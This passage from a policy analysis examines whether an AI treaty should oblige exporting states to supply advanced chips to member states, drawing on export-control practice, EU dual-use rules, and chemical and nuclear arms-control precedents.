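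The Arrangement gives B very little protection against a refusal by A. The notices cover only sales to non-members, so A has nothing to report if it refuses to sell to B, a fellow member. The founding document does say that the Arrangement will not impede genuine civil transactions, but that limits what the members do together, and a state that refuses a sale alone can point to its sole responsibility for the decision. Even the advisory papers that the members adopt are not binding. Russia, Ukraine and the United States all still belong, probably in part because membership requires so little of them.

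Defenders can also argue that issuing licences by consensus would let a single member block them. The Arrangement's members already change its control lists by consensus, as do those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological goods. In 2024 the European Commission referred to reports that Russia had blocked new controls on emerging technologies. EU states accepted commitments outside the Arrangement, and in 2025 the EU added its own entries for chips with a TPP of 6,000 or more. In November 2026 it extended them to some data-centre chips with a TPP as low as 1,600, according to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). If the Arrangement had also issued licences by consensus, Russia could have blocked those too. Even the EU, which has a single list, leaves licences for sales outside the bloc to national authorities.

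The same episode counts against the hope that agreed lists will hold a treaty together. The members could not keep their lists up to date, even though agreeing on what to control is the easy part.

### Leverage, for security and for other things

A government that can refuse the next chip shipment can also set conditions for approving it. The best example is G42, an Emirati company. From 2023 the United States required a licence for advanced chips going to the United Arab Emirates, and it granted some only after months of negotiation. G42 sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and partnered with Microsoft, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025). Defenders of national export controls argue that the same pressure would make a treaty partner comply. The exporting state can stop deliveries the day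 it sees a problem, without waiting for a council to find a breach.

The US Code's *Statement of policy* (2019) allows export controls to keep other countries from gaining military potential that would harm US security and, where necessary, to significantly further US foreign policy. The distinction matters for a treaty because critics who accept the first purpose often resist the second. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would get a refusal lifted. If A objects to a tenant or a shareholder, the operator can remove them. If A wants a lower tariff or a United Nations vote from B, the operator can't provide it, however many inspections it passes.

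G42's case fits the security purpose fairly well, since its Chinese ties were the source of the worry, but later American practice fits less well. President Trump views chip exports as a bargaining tool in talks with other countries, according to Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House*. In January 2026 his administration moved Nvidia's H200, a chip more powerful than the H100, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) lists the conditions: testing in the United States before export, a cap at half of domestic sales, and a 25 percent charge paid to the Treasury. The cap limits what China gains, but the charge does nothing for security. An exporter that sells to its main rival for a fee will struggle to convince B that its refusals are purely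 about risk.

Leverage such as the threat of revoking a facility licence is weak if A might refuse the chips anyway. The Carnegie Endowment warned that leverage from chip controls may erode as China learns to make advanced chips at scale, and that the January 2025 rule could look coercive to the almost two dozen NATO states it placed in the restricted middle tier. China has leverage too. It suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November 2026, and its Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures over new American chip curbs, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Leaving export decisions to each member would protect that ban as well.

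Chris McGuire makes the most ambitious version of the leverage argument in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, thinks tighter controls could widen the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He expects that China would then accept limits on its own AI to get limits on America's, and would keep to them for fear of being caught. Paul Triolo argues, by contrast, that a strategy of open denial makes technical talks harder, and Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations would consider loosening controls in exchange for a safety pact, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. Nobody has tested McGuire's prediction. Even if he is right about China, his argument gives a country like B no reason to sign, because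 B has no frontier AI to limit and mainly wants to buy chips.

### Keeping chips out of the negotiation

A treaty that did not regulate chip exports might be easier to agree on. Most of the evidence comes from talks between the United States and China. Scott Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, thinks their 2024 meeting failed because the United States sent technical experts while China sent foreign-policy officials who wanted US export controls lifted. Singer would reject any "chips for safety" deal, in which the United States eased its controls in return for Chinese safety commitments.

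In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary published in July, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose keeping export controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models off the agenda of US-China talks. Officials would compare methods for testing models and reducing risks, and neither side would make its own precautions depend on the other's. Americans who want tighter export controls could then support the talks, and the United States would not use the talks to hold back Chinese AI. The second point matters because commentators linked to Chinese state television have warned that safety talks could become another form of containment.

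Their advice supports only part of the case, though. MacCarthy and Schonander also oppose making a binding treaty, or even shared norms, a goal of the dialogue. They describe an exchange of good practice, which needs no reward because nobody gives anything up. B does give something up under a treaty that puts inspectors into its data centres, so the same reasoning does not apply.

Events since July suggest that talks, at least, can continue without chips on the agenda. The US Trade Representative said that export controls were not on the AI agenda in September, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. In November the Commerce Department tightened its rules on remote access three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Trump still announced "joint guardrails" on AI on his return, but he gave no details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting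 with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Neither government has yet promised the other a major concession.

American politics gives drafters a more practical reason to avoid the subject. A treaty that gave a foreign body part of the decision over chip exports would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate. Congressional leaders have agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence package, according to *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs* (The Business Times, 5 December 2026). The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, a generation beyond the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed the AI Overwatch Act, Representative Brian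 Mast's bill, in January because he thought it would tie the president's hands. Both sides wanted Washington to control the chips, but they disagreed about whether Congress or the president should do it.

Leaving chips out of the treaty could also lose signatures from other countries, because most of those that host data centres but make no chips would probably want to discuss them.

### What B would get

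Under this model, A may refuse to export any of B's 50,000 chips, however well B has complied. A may also approve the chips and then withdraw its approval before they ship, since the American government can revise, suspend or revoke any export licence. According to a rule notice in BIS's *Export Administration Regulations*, it can revoke a licence even when nobody has broken a rule, including for a foreign policy interest that arises later.

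A might also want the chips, or the data centres, for itself. According to WGCU, Trump said in November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. Last year Senator Jim Banks tried to give American buyers first claim on AI chips. Neither idea depends on whether B's operator is trustworthy.

Defenders can reply that a member with the power to refuse exports will not necessarily use it often. Under the Export Administration Regulations' *National security*, the general US policy for most goods controlled for national security is to approve sales outside a list of countries of concern unless there is a significant risk of diversion to them. Nvidia and AMD also want customers, and a clean inspection record would give A's officials a reason to approve sales. This is less reassuring for AI chips, which face stricter rules, and B would still depend on A's goodwill.

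The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) describes a US law that required the president to certify countries with good enough export controls of their own. With few exceptions, the government could not then restrict exports to a certified country. By 1991 no president had certified one. Defenders of national discretion will take this as proof that governments keep the decision even when the law takes it from them, so a treaty may as well leave it to them openly. B could instead conclude that an exporter allowed to decide which countries qualify will decide that none do.

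The defenders' better reply is that B joins for safety. Supporters of guaranteed access are right that B would get most of the safety benefit without joining, but a country that fears AI more than it wants chips may still sign to strengthen the treaty. A country that mainly wants chips has no reason to sign, and the drafters would mislead it if they presented membership as a way to get chips.

Drafters could instead narrow A's discretion, letting it refuse exports on security grounds but not to extract concessions. That would keep the part of the case that critics accept. But A would cite security for both kinds of refusal, and if its evidence were secret, B could not contradict it.

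## The case for common rules in place of national controls

Under common rules, members would apply one shared set of export controls to the rest of the world and would drop or pool their controls on each other. An exporting state would no longer decide by itself whether to supply another member, so it could not pass off a political refusal as a security one. Some developing states have long interpreted the Chemical Weapons Convention as requiring something close to this arrangement among its members.

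### What separate controls cost the members

National controls treat equally careful operators differently. A data centre on A's territory can buy A's chips without an export licence, while B's operator, which has passed the same inspection, needs A's permission. A can also rank its partners. The American rule of January 2025 favoured eighteen close allies, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that even allies in the middle tier criticised it strongly. When the government rescinded the rule, it kept the laws that authorised it, so a later administration could draw up new tiers. A facility exemption would leave that power in place and only forbid its use against licensed facilities, whereas common rules would remove it for all shipments between members.

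A powerful member can put pressure on exporters as well as buyers. Chinese chip factories depend on the older, deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines that ASML makes in the Netherlands, and ASML earned a third of its 2025 revenue in China. After years of American pressure, the Netherlands has repeatedly restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China. *Why the Netherlands Must Hold the Line on ASML*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, warns that this leaves the country vulnerable to Chinese retaliation. The Match Act would set the Netherlands and Japan a 150-day deadline, after which the United States would enforce its own DUV controls, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). If members made such decisions together, the United States could not give one of them an ultimatum, and China would have less reason to retaliate against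 any one of them.

Buyers can also exploit differences between national systems. Suppose a dishonest buyer applies to the American, Dutch and Japanese governments for similar chipmaking machines, and each has a 5 percent chance (an invented figure) of wrongly approving the sale. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one approves is 14 percent (1 − 0.95³), compared with 5 percent for a single, equally reliable office. The real difference would be smaller because governments share some information about refusals. The argument is also weaker for finished AI chips, most of which come under American law wherever they are made, so the buyer has mainly one government to deceive.

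### What the AI proposals would pool

The most detailed proposal is the Secure Chips Agreement in Belfield (2024), *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. It is modeled on Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which, as Belfield describes it, restricts members from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to states that do not comply with international safeguards. The agreement would restrict exports of the most advanced AI chips, which make up less than 1 percent of high-end chips, in the same way. An international AI agency would help write the safeguards and monitor compliance. Members could not export large quantities of these chips to a state that had not been found compliant, though they could reassess that state later.

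Governments would move from national controls to common rules in four steps. First, they would give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its transfers in a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies. Second, they would audit suppliers at random and make the last recorded holder responsible for any diverted chip. Third, they would require security features in the chips themselves, such as a location check that times how long a chip takes to answer a signal. Fourth, they would withhold chips from states outside the agency. The first three steps strengthen existing controls, and Belfield thinks governments can take them without committing to the fourth.

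Belfield expects the threat of withholding chips to work because a country cut off from new generations of chips soon falls behind. Exporting states would also have their own reason to enforce the agreement: they would not want to supply a "compute haven" that undercut their safety rules as a tax haven undercuts taxes.

Under Belfield's proposal, members must refuse to sell to a state that does not comply but have no duty to sell to one that does, so A could still turn down B's order after B had passed every inspection. Approval also applies to countries rather than individual facilities, so a well-run hospital data centre would lose its chip supply if B's government failed to regulate an AI developer in another city.

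Belfield concedes that the agreement could look unfair, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does to its critics, and that large chip importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent it. The agency would more likely begin with American allies, without China. That was a reasonable plan in 2024, when Belfield could say that every important supplier was an ally. Chinese chipmakers have since taken over much of their home market, so a group without China would have less to withhold.

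*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier paper that shares an author with the MIRI draft, suggests a simpler arrangement. Members could share a list of countries subject to controls on AI chips and their main components, and a sale would then in effect need a licence from an international authority. The list could name either the countries that may not buy or those that may, depending on the risk.

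Whether the list names forbidden or permitted buyers matters a great deal to B if members can change the list only by consensus. If it names forbidden buyers, B can buy until every member agrees to add it, so one friendly government can protect it. If it names permitted buyers, B cannot buy until every member agrees to admit it, so A regains its veto.

Scher and Thiergart do not settle whether the international licence would be enough by itself. If it were, A could influence the decision only through its vote in the authority. If A's own licence were still necessary, A could refuse as before. Scher and Thiergart also observe that verification is easier when fewer governments hold large numbers of chips, and that export controls help to concentrate the chips. An authority that gave this point a lot of weight might refuse B a licence just to avoid having another country to inspect.

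*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a "Compute Pause Button", gives the clearest division of labour. An oversight council convened under the G7, the OECD or the United Nations would set the technical thresholds, keep the list of controlled chips and classify buyers to determine who may have chips and how many. National agencies would then grant or refuse each licence based on the chip, the buyer, the intended use and the quantity. This follows the Wassenaar Arrangement, although Al Ramiah and colleagues also say that voluntary measures will not be enough for frontier AI. A's officials could no longer approve sales above a buyer's quota, but they could still refuse a sale within it.

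*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a report on chips with built-in compliance checks, describes a similar combination of shared safety norms among members and coordinated restrictions on everyone else. Under its proposal, the checks would also apply to chips that go to risky actors inside member states, so chip trade between members would not be completely unrestricted.

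These proposals, like the ban on unauthorised chip sales in the draft by Scher and colleagues, commit members to refusing the same buyers. None clearly commits them to approving the same buyers, which is what B wants. They would close gaps between exporters, but A could still use its controls to pressure B. To prevent that, drafters would have to add that an approval under the common rules is final and that no member may block the shipment.

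### What EU members have pooled

The European Union is the best working example of common rules, though its members have mostly given up export controls on each other while keeping their own licensing for sales elsewhere.

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), a Dutch firm can send most goods on the common dual-use list to Germany without a licence. To send them to Brazil, it needs a licence from the Dutch authorities. That licence is valid throughout the Union, so the goods can leave through Hamburg. According to the regulation's preamble, free movement inside the Union depends on a common control system.

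Other members have a say in some licences. If the goods are in Belgium when the firm applies, the Dutch authorities must consult Belgium, which normally has 10 working days to object. An objection binds the Dutch, and silence counts as consent. The Dutch must also check whether any member has refused an essentially identical sale and consult that member. They may still approve the sale, but must then explain their decision to all the other members. A member of the Wassenaar Arrangement that approves a sale another has refused only has to report it.

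Free movement has exceptions. Goods in the regulation's Annex IV need a permit even between members. They include stealth technology, according to EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, and most nuclear-related items, according to *Intra-Union Transfer of Dual-Use Items*, a page from Austria's economy ministry (BMWET). A member may also require a permit for other goods if it knows they will be sent on, unprocessed, to a destination outside the Union for which it would have required a licence. Weapons come under separate rules, which ease deliveries to certified defence companies.

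Members may also add their own controls on exports from the Union, for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands did so in September 2023, when it began requiring a national licence for certain DUV machines made by ASML that were not on the EU list (Mayer Brown, 2023). The government reasoned that chips made with such equipment could contribute crucially to advanced weapons. *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (Dutch government, 2024) announced a wider version a year later, and *Klever* (Dutch government, 2025) added some measuring and inspection equipment.

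Shipments to other EU countries needed no Dutch licence, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Netherlands to introduce supplemental export controls for advanced semiconductor production equipment* (2023). A German factory could therefore buy the machines freely, and a German dealer could in principle have resold one to China. The regulation partly closes this gap by letting Germany require a licence for goods on a published Dutch list if it has told the exporter that the goods may be intended for uses that threaten public security.

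The EU's first published collection of national control lists included Spanish controls on quantum computing and additive manufacturing, according to WTTL's *EU compiling national export controls lists*. The EU's common list for 2025 added controls on lithography machines, according to the slides *EU Export Controls regulatory updates*. By then, the Netherlands had been controlling its machines on its own for about two years.

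The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) warned that a patchwork of national controls could fragment the single market, and that recent developments had exposed member states to geopolitical pressure. The Commission's remedies were mild, including a high-level forum and voluntary coordination of national lists before governments adopt them (European Commission factsheet, 2024). The Commission's *EU bolsters economic security with Recommendation on export controls* (2025) set out how governments could share their plans.

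The Dutch government itself asked for better coordination "without questioning the existing competencies at its core". Bora and Rueda (2025) find that EU law still provides only coordination mechanisms, and that resistance from the larger member states is a major obstacle to a unified policy. When the Dutch rejected the Match Act in November 2026, they insisted that export control decisions must remain national, IO+ reports. They wanted to keep the decision, although supporters of common rules would expect a small exporter under this much pressure to want to share it with its neighbours.

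EU members therefore give each other most of what B is asking for, without a shared licensing office. In return, each has to trust the others' officials at the EU's outer border, because goods sent to a member with lax controls can be exported from there. They accept this within a customs union with a common court, and they still exclude the goods they consider most sensitive. The drafters of an AI treaty would have to decide whether AI chips belong with ordinary dual-use goods or with stealth technology. Governments that fear a catastrophe from advanced AI would probably group them with stealth technology, at least until they had some years of experience with the inspectors.

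An AI treaty could easily borrow the EU rule that a member may not put stricter conditions on sending goods to another member than on exporting the same goods to an outside country. This would not guarantee B any chips, but it would stop A from offering a non-member terms that it refused to B.

### If the shared body is slow, blocked or wrong

If the members created a single licensing body whose approvals were final, critics would object that it could take months to decide on each order, that rival governments could paralyse it, and that nobody could take back chips it had approved by mistake.

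Supporters can meet the first complaint with deadlines like Belgium's 10 days. Shared bodies can also act quickly when their rules allow it. The EU's general licences are standing permissions to export certain goods to certain destinations. In an emergency, the European Commission can remove a country from them immediately, and the European Parliament or the member governments can object afterwards. According to EUR-Lex, the EU removed Russia from these licences because of its attack on Ukraine.

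Deadlock is hard to prevent under common rules. A body that needs every member's consent will stall, as the Wassenaar Arrangement did over emerging technologies. In the EU, the Commission's changes to the common control list take effect unless the Parliament or the Council, which represents the governments, objects within two months. A treaty body's decisions could likewise stand unless a large majority of members overruled them. But the United States and China would be unlikely to accept a system in which other countries could outvote them on chips. If they kept their vetoes, a country refused chips by one could no longer turn to the other.

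National licensing authorities also make mistakes, and a shared body could draw on what several governments know about a buyer. But the shared body's mistakes would reach further, because a buyer it wrongly cleared could order from every member at once, and one it wrongly refused would have no other member to turn to.

To reduce the harm from a wrong approval, Belfield suggests that manufacturers could limit how fast some chips exchange data. This would make it hard to join them into a cluster large enough for frontier training, so members could export them to countries that they would not trust with ordinary chips. The feature still needs research and development, and it would not help a buyer who was wrongly refused.

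Another difficulty, according to Scher and Thiergart, is that shared export controls are hard to make robust against a country that later breaks the agreement. An exporter that left could sell to anyone, and the remaining members might by then have dismantled their own licensing offices. The safest answer is to have national agencies carry out the common rules, as they do in the EU and would under the plan of Al Ramiah and colleagues. Members would then keep the staff and legal powers they needed if the common system failed, but A would also keep the means to refuse B.

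## Have arms treaties stopped members from controlling exports to each other?

If national agencies carry out the common rules, one member can still refuse to export chips to another, and only the treaty's promise of access restrains it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention already contain similar promises. Each limits a weapon while protecting members' trade in the related civilian technology. Exporting governments signed all three and still required licences for exports to other members, including those in good standing.

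### What members of the Chemical Weapons Convention owe each other

Ordinary industries use many of the same chemicals as weapons makers. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in ballpoint ink and can be made into mustard gas in one step. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, therefore mostly restricts what chemicals are used for, and members may make and trade most of them for peaceful purposes.

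The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further than the other two treaties in limiting trade restrictions between members. Under Article XI, paragraph 2(c), members may not maintain among themselves any restrictions, including those in other international agreements, that are "incompatible with the obligations undertaken under this Convention" and would impede peaceful trade in chemicals. Under paragraph 2(e), they undertake to review their existing rules on the chemical trade and make them consistent with the Convention's object and purpose.

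Suppose an ink company in B orders thiodiglycol from A, and A refuses the export licence. B will argue that both countries are parties, that ink is a peaceful purpose and that the refusal impedes trade. A will reply that the Convention bars only restrictions "incompatible" with its obligations, and that licensing is how A meets them. Article I forbids A to help anyone make chemical weapons, and Article VI requires it to ensure that toxic chemicals and their ingredients change hands only for permitted purposes. A can add that paragraph 2 of Article XI opens with "Subject to the provisions of this Convention", which seems to put the duty to prevent weapons first.

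Article XI does not settle the argument because it sets no standard for how strong A's suspicion must be and names nobody to judge it. Under Article XIV, the two governments can take a dispute to the International Court of Justice only if both agree, so A can keep the case out of court.

### The Australia Group

The export licensing that B would face is older than the Convention. Brockmann (2025), in *The Australia Group at 40*, traces it to the Iran-Iraq war of the 1980s, when a United Nations investigation into chemical attacks revealed that the ingredients and equipment had come from several Western states. Fifteen governments responded in 1985 by forming the Australia Group, an informal arrangement for coordinating export controls on chemical and biological goods. Its members now include 42 states and the European Union, but not Russia, China or Iran.

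The members agree on common lists of ingredients, equipment and disease agents, and each licenses exports under its own law. They also have a "no undercut" policy, which members of the Wassenaar Arrangement do not. Before approving a sale that another member has refused, a member consults the one that refused it. One member's refusal can therefore make it harder for a buyer to get the same goods from another.

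On 6 August 1992, four weeks before the negotiating conference adopted the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Australia Group's members pledged to review their export restrictions "with the aim of removing such measures for the benefit of States Parties" that fully complied. *The Australia Group and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, an editorial from September 1993, quotes the pledge and treats the Group as a stopgap. It argues that if inspections created enough confidence that no party was seeking chemical weapons, governments would need to monitor the trade but not restrict it.

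The members were already hedging by the end of that year. In November, a British MP asked whether signatories should stay under the Group's controls. According to Hansard (1992), the record of the UK Parliament, the minister Douglas Hogg replied that the Group would review its work for consistency with the Convention, each state applied its own controls, and Britain would seek to keep effective ones. In December, according to the Australia Group (1993), the members agreed that the Group had a "continuing and important role".

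The Australia Group (1994) then reaffirmed the pledge and defended the licensing in the same statement. It argued that some countries still had active weapons programmes, that exporters must not help them even by accident, and that licences fulfil Article I. It said licences were also consistent with Article XI because they were "focussed solely" on preventing help to banned activities. Members have held this position since. The Group's *Relationship with the CWC and the BWC* calls the Group an effective means of carrying out the Convention's obligations, and in June 2026 the Australia Group (2026) stated that all participants "maintain sovereign control" over licensing and judge proliferation risks for themselves.

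The defence has some merit. A government that requires licences for thiodiglycol exports may still approve nearly every order. The Convention's inspectors, from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), visit a sample of declared plants and could miss a small hidden programme, so an exporter has some reason to do its own checking.

But the members have promised very little. Brockmann reports that under the Group's guidelines they undertake not to impede trade that "could not contribute to" chemical or biological weapons or terrorism. Almost any dual-use shipment could contribute. A glass-lined reactor vessel for making medicines could also be used to make nerve agent, so the undertaking does not protect a medicine maker who orders one.

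The pledge was also weak because it would have benefited only parties "acting in full compliance", and nobody agreed on who would decide which parties qualified. The OPCW can act against a member, as it did in 2021 when it suspended some of Syria's rights, but exporters also make their own findings. The United States has accused Iran since 2018 of failing to declare past chemical weapons activities, and on that view Iran would not qualify even if the pledge still applied. Paragraph 7 of the draft AI clause avoids this problem by leaving decisions about compliance to the technical body.

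### Three decades of the same complaint

Iran suffered the chemical attacks that led to the Group's creation and is now among the Group's most persistent critics. In a statement to the Convention's fifth review conference, Iran (2023) complained of "persistent non-compliance" by certain parties and asked for an action plan against restrictive measures on exports. The Non-Aligned Movement (2025), a grouping of some 120 mostly developing states, made similar demands in a joint statement with China. They called for the removal of discriminatory restrictions between parties, which they consider contrary to the letter and spirit of the Convention, and asked other members to consider a plan of action they had proposed in 2007.

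Neither statement names a shipment that an exporter refused, and the complaint would be stronger with examples. Both also fail to distinguish the Group's licensing of listed goods from broad economic sanctions, such as those on Iran, which do more damage. China's part in the complaint is awkward as well, since it uses export bans on critical minerals against its own rivals.

The critics have had some formal success. In OPCW (2007), the parties asked for more "intensive consultations" on concrete measures. The OPCW's *Components of an Agreed Framework for the Full Implementation of Article XI* (2011) then listed the measures: training for customs officers, laboratory instruments for developing countries, journal subscriptions, sponsored places at scientific conferences, and a database of experts. The 2011 decision does not mention export controls, although Article XI restricts trade barriers.

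At the 2013 review conference, the parties repeated Article XI's promises almost word for word, including the one to review national rules. The OPCW report contains no date for that review and no request to report on it. In the same report, the parties welcomed the practice of deciding by consensus. They can vote on matters of substance if consensus fails, but as long as they prefer not to, any member of the Australia Group can keep export licences off the agenda.

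The next opportunity came in 2023, but the conference deadlocked over a different dispute. Russia and Syria blocked the final document because it mentioned Syria's use of chemical weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC Review Conference Fails to Achieve Consensus*. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, says the conference ended with only a procedural report. The Non-Aligned Movement also complains that between 2018 and 2024 the OPCW moved considerable sums out of the programme that pays for cooperation and assistance, which serves as a substitute for trade.

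Outside the Convention, the law has mostly moved in favor of exporting states. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, obliges every state to maintain effective export controls against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Brockmann finds that most states that have introduced controls since then use some version of the Australia Group's lists. After 2004 it was much harder to argue that export licensing is itself illegitimate, though the resolution does not specify which buyers a government may refuse.

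China took the dispute to the UN General Assembly, which adopted resolutions on "peaceful uses" of technology in 2021, 2022 and 2024. Every Australia Group member voted against them or abstained. Brockmann attributes developing states' support for the resolutions to long-standing grievances about sanctions and licensing decisions. The votes can embarrass an exporter but have not led to any shipments.

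### A nuclear ban with a promise attached

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognizes five of its members as nuclear-weapon states. All other members accept safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses accounting, seals, cameras and inspections to check that nobody is diverting nuclear material to bombs.

Article III.2 of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars parties from providing nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process, use or produce it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless the material comes under safeguards. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.

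The difference that matters for drafters of an AI treaty is that an outsider can check whether an exporter has kept Article III.2, because it names the goods and the condition. Nobody can check Article IV in the same way, since the exporter decides what is possible. Article IV also lacks the chemical treaty's ban on restrictions between members. An exporter that sells B nothing has not broken Article III.2, and B would find it very hard to prove a breach of Article IV.

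Article III.2 of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was at first close to a facility rule, because safeguards had to cover only the goods supplied and the material made with them. A country outside the treaty could buy a reactor, put it under inspection and run an uninspected one next door. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, now 48 governments, formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In 1992 the group ended this practice by making "full-scope" safeguards, which cover all of a country's nuclear material, a condition for supplying reactors and fuel to any non-nuclear-weapon state. The treaty's members endorsed the condition in 1995.

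The chemical suppliers' club is in tension with the chemical treaty's promise. The nuclear suppliers' club at first strengthened the nuclear treaty's ban, and most importing members had no reason to object to a rule that withheld reactors from countries outside the treaty. The disputes were over a narrower set of goods.

### Enrichment plants, even for members in good standing

An enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or, if it runs longer, bomb material. A reprocessing plant separates plutonium from spent fuel. Both are lawful under Article IV if the IAEA inspects them, but a country that owns one is much closer to a weapon than a country that only buys fuel.

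The Suppliers Group's guidelines have always called for restraint in selling this technology. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed refusing it to every state that did not already have a full-scale working plant, whatever its record. Other suppliers objected to permanently dividing states into those with the technology and those without it, and the Group took until 2011 to agree on criteria for buyers instead. A buyer must belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and comply fully with it, have no serious safeguards breach under consideration by the IAEA's board, have effective export controls, and accept the IAEA's more intrusive inspections or an approved regional equivalent.

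A buyer that meets every criterion in the Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines still has no right to be supplied. Each supplier may weigh any other factor it considers relevant, and suppliers of enrichment equipment are supposed to sell it on terms that prevent the buyer from copying it or learning how it works. An exporter can also set stricter conditions than the guidelines require. In its 2009 cooperation agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing on its territory, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows both.

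This is the clearest evidence that a general promise of access does not hold for the most dangerous goods, even where inspectors are in place and the buyer has done nothing wrong. It weakens the case for a facility exemption less than it might seem, because the closest counterpart to an enrichment plant is a chip factory, and neither the draft clause nor Scher and colleagues would promise members chipmaking equipment. AI chips are more like reactor fuel because they are short-lived.

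The comparison is imperfect because reactor fuel needs much more work before it can go into a bomb, whereas a large enough cluster of chips is already dangerous. An exporter who saw 50,000 chips as equivalent to an enrichment plant would want B to meet the 2011 criteria, and even then would want the final decision on the export.

### Listed reactors in India

India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and would not give up its nuclear weapons, which ruled out full-scope safeguards. Under the 1992 rule, suppliers therefore could not sell it reactors or fuel, apart from a few older contracts. In September 2008 the Suppliers Group made an exception for India.

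Under a plan agreed with the United States in 2006, India first listed 14 of its 22 power reactors, built or under construction, as civilian and promised to put them under IAEA safeguards by 2014. The other eight stayed outside safeguards, along with its weapons facilities. India also promised to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, tighten its export controls and accept an additional inspection agreement. In return, the Suppliers Group allowed its members to transfer listed nuclear goods to India for peaceful purposes and for use in safeguarded civil facilities.

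The arrangement for India's reactors is the closest nuclear case to a facility exemption. Indian facilities that are listed and inspected may receive goods that other facilities in the country may not. India's reactors had been running well below capacity because they were short of uranium, and Russia, France and Kazakhstan soon began selling fuel for the listed ones.

Under the agreed wording, however, suppliers "may transfer". The exception lifted a ban on sales but did not require anyone to sell, and each exporter moved at its own pace. Australia, which has some of the world's largest uranium reserves, signed a supply agreement with India only in 2014, and Japan signed a nuclear agreement in 2016. American companies sold India no power reactors in the decade after the exception, largely because they feared liability under a 2010 Indian law. For B, this means that a list of inspected facilities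 can make sales lawful and still leave the operator waiting six years for a particular government to agree.

In 1963 the United States agreed to supply enriched uranium for thirty years to two reactors at Tarapur, near Mumbai, which were under safeguards. India's nuclear test in 1974 led Congress to require safeguards on all of a country's peaceful nuclear activities as a condition of nuclear exports. American deliveries stopped, although Tarapur had not broken its own inspection terms. In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead. A licensed data centre could likewise lose its supply of chips if the exporting state objected to something the data centre's government did elsewhere in the country.

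India therefore asked for assurances of supply as well as permission when it negotiated the later deal. The United States promised to support an Indian fuel reserve against interruptions and, if supplies failed, to work with India to bring together other friendly suppliers. India's safeguards agreement also mentions "corrective measures" that India may take if foreign fuel stops, but does not make clear what they are.

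These remedies would work poorly for chips, which do not keep for decades as uranium does. The IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan also relies on uranium's long shelf life. Since 2019 it has held enough low-enriched uranium for roughly one full load of a large reactor, reserved for countries in good standing whose supply fails for non-commercial reasons. No country had drawn on it by 2025. B also could not easily turn to another supplier, as India turned to France. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each dual-use item the Suppliers Group controls, compared with one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain. A chip treaty would need the duty to supply more than the nuclear treaty does, because its buyers would have fewer alternative suppliers.

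Critics of the Indian exception made two objections that also apply here. One was that India, a non-member, got nuclear trade in return for opening part of its programme to inspection, while members had to open everything. That weakens the reason to join. The draft clause avoids this problem by exempting only facilities in other member states. The other objection was that imported uranium for the 14 listed reactors would free India's own uranium for weapons. A facility rule cannot prevent this kind of substitution. If A ships B 10,000 chips for hospitals, B can move 10,000 chips it already had from hospitals to its air force. B would break no rule on covered purposes, because the restriction would apply only to the delivered chips. To prevent this, drafters would have to apply the purpose list to all large clusters in B.

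### The Biological Weapons Convention

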